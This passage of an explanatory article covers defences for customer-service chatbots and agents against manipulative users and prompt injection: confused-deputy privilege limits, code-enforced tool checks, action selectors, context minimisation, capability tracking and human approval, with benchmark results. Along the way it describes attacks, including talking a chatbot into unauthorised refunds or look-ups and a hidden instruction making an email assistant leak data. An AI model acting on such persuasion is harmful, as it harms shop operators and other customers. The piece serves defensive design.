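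They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that a system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement. The proofs support this if safety means a guarantee that covers every possible model. They do not rule out filters that stop most attacks on a particular model, filters that use as much computing power as the model itself, or filters that can read the model's internal state. Anthropic's probe uses little computing power, but it draws on calculations that the main model has already made, so if the model had solved a puzzle, its activations might show this. Experiments would be needed to find out whether a probe would detect it.

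## Limiting what a persuaded model can do

Since no filter is guaranteed to stop every attack, an operator should assume that a malicious prompt will eventually work and limit the damage in advance. David C recommends judging the possible damage by what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. The furniture shop would never publish a web form that lets anyone view any customer's order and send any sum to any account. If its chatbot has tools that do both, it differs from that form only in that an attacker must first persuade the model.

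OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an AI agent to a customer service employee. The employee has rules to follow, but the company expects customers to mislead him sometimes, so it uses ordinary software to cap the refunds he can give. OpenAI recommends giving an AI agent the controls that a human agent should have in a similar job.

### The confused deputy

David C compares a language model to a confused deputy, a program that uses its own greater rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), this happens because the program holds several kinds of authority and cannot determine which one applies to a request. The shop's chatbot, for example, may connect to the order database with the shop's own credentials while it talks to a single customer. If the customer persuades it to look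 up someone else's order, the database receives a valid request from the shop and answers it.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let R be the set of pairs (s, t) for which s may access t. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a target for a user and

(user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R.

In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary. He has logged in under his own name, and the agent is allowed to use the personnel database for administrative work, so separate checks on the employee and the agent find nothing wrong. The system also has to check whether this employee is allowed to read that database.

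An ordinary program can keep the requester's identity with each request and apply that person's permissions, but a language model cannot do this reliably because everyone's words reach it in one sequence. David C, who expects such models to be confused, therefore recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This rule came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under it, the agent in the salary example would query the database with the employee's rights and get nothing.

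Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that an agent's permissions should be narrower than the user's wherever possible. If U is the set of actions the customer may take, and T is the set the chatbot needs for its job, the chatbot should have at most

U ∩ T.

A customer may close her own account, but a chatbot that handles returns does not need to be able to do it for her. Withholding that ability is an example of least privilege, which means giving a component only the access its task requires. This matters most for honest customers, because if one of them pastes a hostile passage into the chat, it cannot make the chatbot close her account.

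David C's rule also applies to the delivery firm's reports. Whoever wrote a report has no right to order a refund, so a model that has read it should not have the refund tool. The dual-model design follows the same principle by giving such text to a model without tools.

### Rebuilding the shop's chatbot

The shop can apply these ideas without changing the model.

1. It removes from the system prompt everything a customer must not read, such as passwords and unannounced discount codes. It assumes that somebody will eventually get the model to reveal the rest.
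2. Customers log in on the website before the chat opens. The shop's code keeps the customer number outside the model's input.
3. The look-up tool accepts an order number and nothing else. For every look-up, the code adds the customer number from the login and searches for an order that matches both.
4. The refund tool accepts an order number and an item. The code finds the price and delivery date in the shop's records, works out the amount, and pays it to the card used for the purchase.
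5. The code adds up the customer's refunds for the year. If a new one would take the total over a fixed limit, the code sends the claim to a member of staff.
6. The chatbot's own database account can read orders and enter refunds, but cannot reach staff records or anything else. A mistake in the earlier steps then exposes less.

The dishonest customer who wanted store credit sent to an address not on his account may still persuade the model that he deserves the credit, but the refund tool has no field for an address. If he asks about a stranger's order, the model may pass the order number to the look-up tool, but the search will find no match. The shop can keep the sentence in the system prompt about the customer's own orders because it helps the model give a sensible answer, but other customers' privacy no longer depends on it.

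He can still claim that an undamaged lamp arrived broken. Suppose the shop refunds each customer up to $60 a year without an inspection. Then 100 dishonest customers can take at most

100 × $60 = $6,000

a year, whatever they type and however easily the model believes them. An attack success rate gives the shop no such ceiling. A limit on each refund would not give one either, since a customer could ask for $60 twenty times.

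The refund limit slows refunds for honest customers with expensive problems. Someone whose $400 table arrives broken has to wait for a member of staff, whereas the old chatbot might have refunded her at once. Raising the limit would help her, but it would also let a dishonest customer take more.

### Permissions from the account and the operator

Developers who choose which tools a model has may not realize that they also need to check how it uses them. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let the developer choose the tools, but by default none of them checks whether the values in a particular call are permitted. Unless the developer adds that check, a refund of any amount to any account can go ahead if the call is in the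 right format.

Mellafe Zuvic's own version, ScopeGate, is ordinary code that sits between the model and its tools. It allows a call only if the tool is on the operator's list, restricted values such as account numbers are on approved lists, and any sum of money is within a limit. Some tools also require an identifier that stops the same payment from going through twice.

Even a check this simple can contain a mistake. An early version of ScopeGate rejected amounts greater than the ceiling but let through "not a number", a special value that computers never treat as greater than anything. The corrected version requires a finite number between zero and the ceiling. In a later test, an attacking model saw the reason for every refusal and had 40 rounds to adapt. It made 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate blocked all of them. This is good evidence that the code enforces its lists, but the operator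 still has to choose the right entries.

Mellafe Zuvic insists that no part of the lists or limits may come from a model's output at any stage, because the text that corrupts a call could also corrupt the permission for it. When the user may be malicious, the permissions must not come from his request either. The shop's records show which card the customer used to pay for the lamp. If he writes that he has a new card, his message should not add that card to the list, even if a second model reads the message and rates it as reasonable.

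*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) does not meet this standard by itself, because a model writes the system's first set of rules from the user's request. The paper assumes that the user is benign.

Progent also accepts fixed rules that an operator writes by hand, and it applies these first. A call that the fixed rules forbid stays forbidden, whatever the model writes later. If the fixed rules neither allow nor forbid a call, the rules based on the user's request apply. The shop would therefore need to forbid refunds to other accounts explicitly, because they would otherwise fall under rules that the customer can influence.

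### Testing checks outside the model

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent in 2026, and their results differed greatly between applications, which the averages don't show. The table gives the results for a banking assistant, the messaging service Slack, and a workspace assistant that handles email and calendars.

| Application | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, with Progent | Tasks completed under attack, undefended | Tasks completed under attack, with Progent |
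|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

In the banking application, Progent prevented nine-tenths of the successful attacks without reducing the number of completed tasks. In the workspace application, it halved the number of completed tasks and prevented no attacks, because none had succeeded against the undefended agent. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

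Much of the lost usefulness may be due to the model Narisetty and colleagues used, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that both did the tasks and wrote the rules. Shi and colleagues used the stronger GPT-4o for both, and on the full AgentDojo benchmark they cut the attack success rate from 39.9 per cent to 1.0 per cent while the agent stayed about as useful as before. The shop's hand-written limits would need no extra model calls. But every attack in both tests was indirect, so neither result shows how well Progent would work against a user who lies in the request itself.

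*TACT-Bench* is closer to the shop's problem, since its simulated customers try to talk an online retailer's agent into breaking a written policy. One of the defences it tests, Tool-Guard, runs hand-written checks on every call that would change something. Across six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, Tool-Guard reduced the average failure rate from 39.3 per cent to 30.9 per cent.

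That reduction is disappointing for a check that users cannot persuade. One reason is that the failure rate includes wrongful refusals as well as successful attacks. In many of the tests, the customer eventually gives up and asks for something the policy allows, such as a refund to a gift card already on the account. An agent that refuses this request fails the test, and blocking forbidden calls does not prevent such refusals.

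The other reason is that Tool-Guard cannot read the conversation. It checks the values in the call, the current state of the database and the results of earlier look-ups, so it misses violations that are evident only from what the customer said, such as an agent filing a return before the customer has agreed to it. The shop could ask customers to confirm by pressing a button, which would leave a record that the code can check.

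A second defence, Policy-Guard, has another model read the whole conversation before each call. It did slightly better, with a failure rate of 29.9 per cent. But the researchers also computed a score that credits an agent for refusing an attack only to the extent that it completes matching honest requests. Tool-Guard, which is plain code, raised this score by 8.6 percentage points on average and Policy-Guard by only 2.0, so Tool-Guard better balanced refusing attacks with serving honest customers.

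Checks in code, such as a limit on refunds, are also unaffected by a pleasant conversation, while a model's judgement can be swayed by one. When the simulated customer first made an honest, unrelated request in the same conversation, the average failure rate without a defence rose from 39.3 to 56.3 per cent.

### Letting the model only choose an action

The shop could restrict the model further with the action-selector design, in which the model only matches a customer's message to one of a fixed set of actions, such as showing the status of the latest order, linking to the password-change page, or starting a return. Code carries out the chosen action and sends the result directly to the customer. The model does not receive the result and writes no free text.

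Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a version for their own furniture retailer that works by comparing messages. The application turns the customer's message into an embedding, here a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the whole text, and does the same for each approved request. It then measures how similar two embeddings a and b are by the cosine of the angle between them,

(a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

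A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the value is 24/25, or 0.96. The application carries out the closest approved request if it is similar enough, and otherwise refuses.

An attacker can word a message so that the chatbot matches it to the wrong request, but he then gets only an action that the shop was willing to offer him anyway. If the code also checks his login, the action applies only to his own account. He cannot make the chatbot say anything disgraceful, because the shop wrote all of its replies.

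This restriction makes the assistant much less useful. A customer whose sofa came a week late gets no help unless the shop planned for late deliveries, and nobody can ask a follow-up question about an answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that in a similar design for an assistant that manages files, most of the work moves into designing the commands. For a shop with twenty common requests, a menu of buttons might work almost as well. Some actions also need details such as an order number. These are safe if code can check them, but a free-text field such as "reason for return" lets an attacker write text that a member of staff or another model may read later.

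### Removing the customer's words before the reply

Context minimisation lets the model write its own replies, but first deletes the text that could manipulate them. If a customer asks for the price of a sofa and adds a long argument for why the chatbot must offer it at half price, the application deletes the argument before the model writes its reply.

1. The model reads the message and turns it into a database query for the sofa's current price.
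2. The shop's code runs the query.
3. The application removes the customer's message from the model's input.
4. The model writes a reply from the shop's instructions, the query and the result.

In the last step, the model receives no argument that could persuade it. If the car dealer's chatbot had worked this way, it probably would not have agreed to sell a Tahoe for one dollar, because the model writing the answer would not have received the user's demand that it agree.

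The query still comes from the customer's message, so it can contain some of his words. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss this problem in a medical chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms, looks up a diagnosis and then explains it. Deleting the patient's message does not help if the summary repeats an instruction from it. They suggest deleting the summary as well, or replacing it with a form that has no open-ended fields. The shop could likewise restrict its query to a product number and a choice among "price", "size" and "stock".

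This makes the answers less helpful. If a customer asks whether the sofa will fit through a door 75 centimetres wide, the model that writes the reply can give the sofa's dimensions but has no information about the door. It also cannot respond to her being upset or work out what she means by "the other one".

A malicious user can still influence what the chatbot looks up. Another chatbot in the paper answers questions about medicines by showing passages from the official leaflet. A user cannot make it invent a passage but may be able to make it leave out a warning. A similar omission by the shop's chatbot would result in little more than a misleading screenshot.

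### Secrets that a model can use without reading

Some tasks need data that the model should never reveal. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for an agent to work with such data without seeing it. In its system, TACIT, the agent writes short programs in Scala instead of calling tools directly.

In these programs, a capability is a value that gives access to something, such as a file or a network connection. Code without the capability cannot use that file or connection. Before a program runs, the compiler works out which capabilities each part could use and rejects the whole program if any part breaks the rules.

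Secret data arrives in a wrapper labelled "Classified". The agent's program can process the contents only with functions that hold no capabilities, and the result stays in the wrapper. For example, the program could count the words in a secret contract, or have a separate trusted model summarise it and save the summary in a protected file. The compiler rejects a program that tries to send the contract over the network, and if the program prints the contract, the agent receives only asterisks.

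Odersky and colleagues claim that this protects secrets "even if the user prompt itself is hostile". They tested 11 malicious requests, five that asked for secrets directly and six that impersonated someone with authority. Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed secrets in two cases and MiniMax M2.5 in eight, but neither revealed any when the wrapper was used. Eleven requests would be too few to show that a filter rarely fails, but the evidence here comes mainly from the compiler's rules, which apply to any program the agent writes.

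TACIT is designed only to keep secrets from the model and the company that hosts it, both of which it treats as untrusted. A second output shows classified data in full on the user's screen. This is sensible when the user owns the secrets, as a programmer working on her own project does. At the furniture shop, the user may be the attacker, so the shop would have to remove that output or have its code check the customer's account before showing anything.

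With that change, the chatbot could, for example, arrange for a courier to collect a parcel from another customer's address without being able to tell anyone the address. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that information could still leak through the time a program takes to run, and that the guarantee does not cover outside programs that the agent starts.

The loss of usefulness seems small. On the retail part of a customer-service benchmark, three models' completion rates were 0.9 to 3.7 percentage points higher when they wrote Scala than when they called tools in the ordinary way. On a benchmark of software repairs, the score of the one model tested fell from 43.3 to 41.7 per cent. The main drawback is the work of building the system. The reusable part is about 1,000 lines of code, and the retail and airline applications each needed a few hundred more.

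### Human approval

Many applications ask for confirmation before doing anything important. If the chatbot asks, "Shall I refund $80 to this account?", an honest customer can catch a mistake, including one caused by a passage she pasted in without understanding it. But a dishonest customer will approve his own request, as he did with the store credit.

Progent can also ask a person to approve any rule that would allow more than the current ones do, but this gives no protection if that person is the attacker.

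Requiring approval for refunds protects the shop only if the approval comes from an employee with independent evidence. If the request contains only the chatbot's summary, the employee may be reading a better-written version of the customer's false story. The employee should also see the order record, the customer's earlier claims and, for an expensive item, a photograph or the item itself.

A person who approves a model's actions should approve each exact action. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* analyses an email assistant whose user approves each reply. If her approval permits the next use of the sending tool, a hidden instruction can make the assistant use that permission to send her private data before it sends the reply. Approving only the exact message prevents this, because the tool cannot send anything else. Likewise, if a shop's chatbot can issue refunds, an employee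 should approve an $80 refund for one lamp to the original card, not the chatbot's use of the refund tool.

Staff have limited time and attention, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers approve unsafe actions. Suppose the shop receives 300 refund claims a day and each takes two minutes to review, for a total of ten hours. If the limits in code settle nine claims in ten, the remaining 30 take one hour, and the employee can probably review them properly. In tests by Shi and colleagues on AgentDojo, only 6 per cent of Progent's changes to its rules required approval, which suggests that a system can keep requests for approval rare.

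### Where limits on action do not help

All of these measures control what a model does with its tools, but a user who wants instructions for a weapon needs only the text of the reply. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks on text output from Progent's scope, and Narisetty and colleagues describe harmful text as a gap in every defence that works by controlling actions. The furniture shop's rebuilt chatbot still runs on the same general-purpose model, so it may give the same answer to a successful jailbreak.

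A user can also embarrass a company by getting its chatbot to say something funny or insulting about it, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call a "screenshot attack". A refund limit doesn't prevent this, but the action selector does because it doesn't allow free conversation. Context minimisation makes the attack harder.

Limits based on a user's rights also cannot stop him from misusing those rights. A salesman who is about to join a competitor may ask the company's assistant for a list of every customer. If his job entitles him to read each record, the assistant is not a confused deputy when it produces the list. The company could cap the number of records anyone can export in a day, and monitoring might reveal an unusual request, but both would sometimes hinder a colleague who has a good reason for a large export. The false claim about the lamp is also a misuse of a right the user has,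 since the shop wants customers to be able to report damage.

General assistants are the hardest case because people value them for handling tasks that nobody listed in advance, whereas the furniture shop can list what its chatbot needs to do. A coding agent may need to install software, run commands and read unfamiliar websites, sometimes all for one request. Restricting it to trusted sources makes it safer but much less useful, according to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, and asking for approval at every step defeats the purpose of having an agent. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on the current kind of language model, and recommend building agents for particular applications instead.

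An operator can still run a general agent with the user's own permissions, inside a closed environment containing nothing that belongs to anyone else. This protects the operator and its other users, but it protects outsiders less, because a user can ask the agent to write an attack and then carry it out from their own computer. David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.
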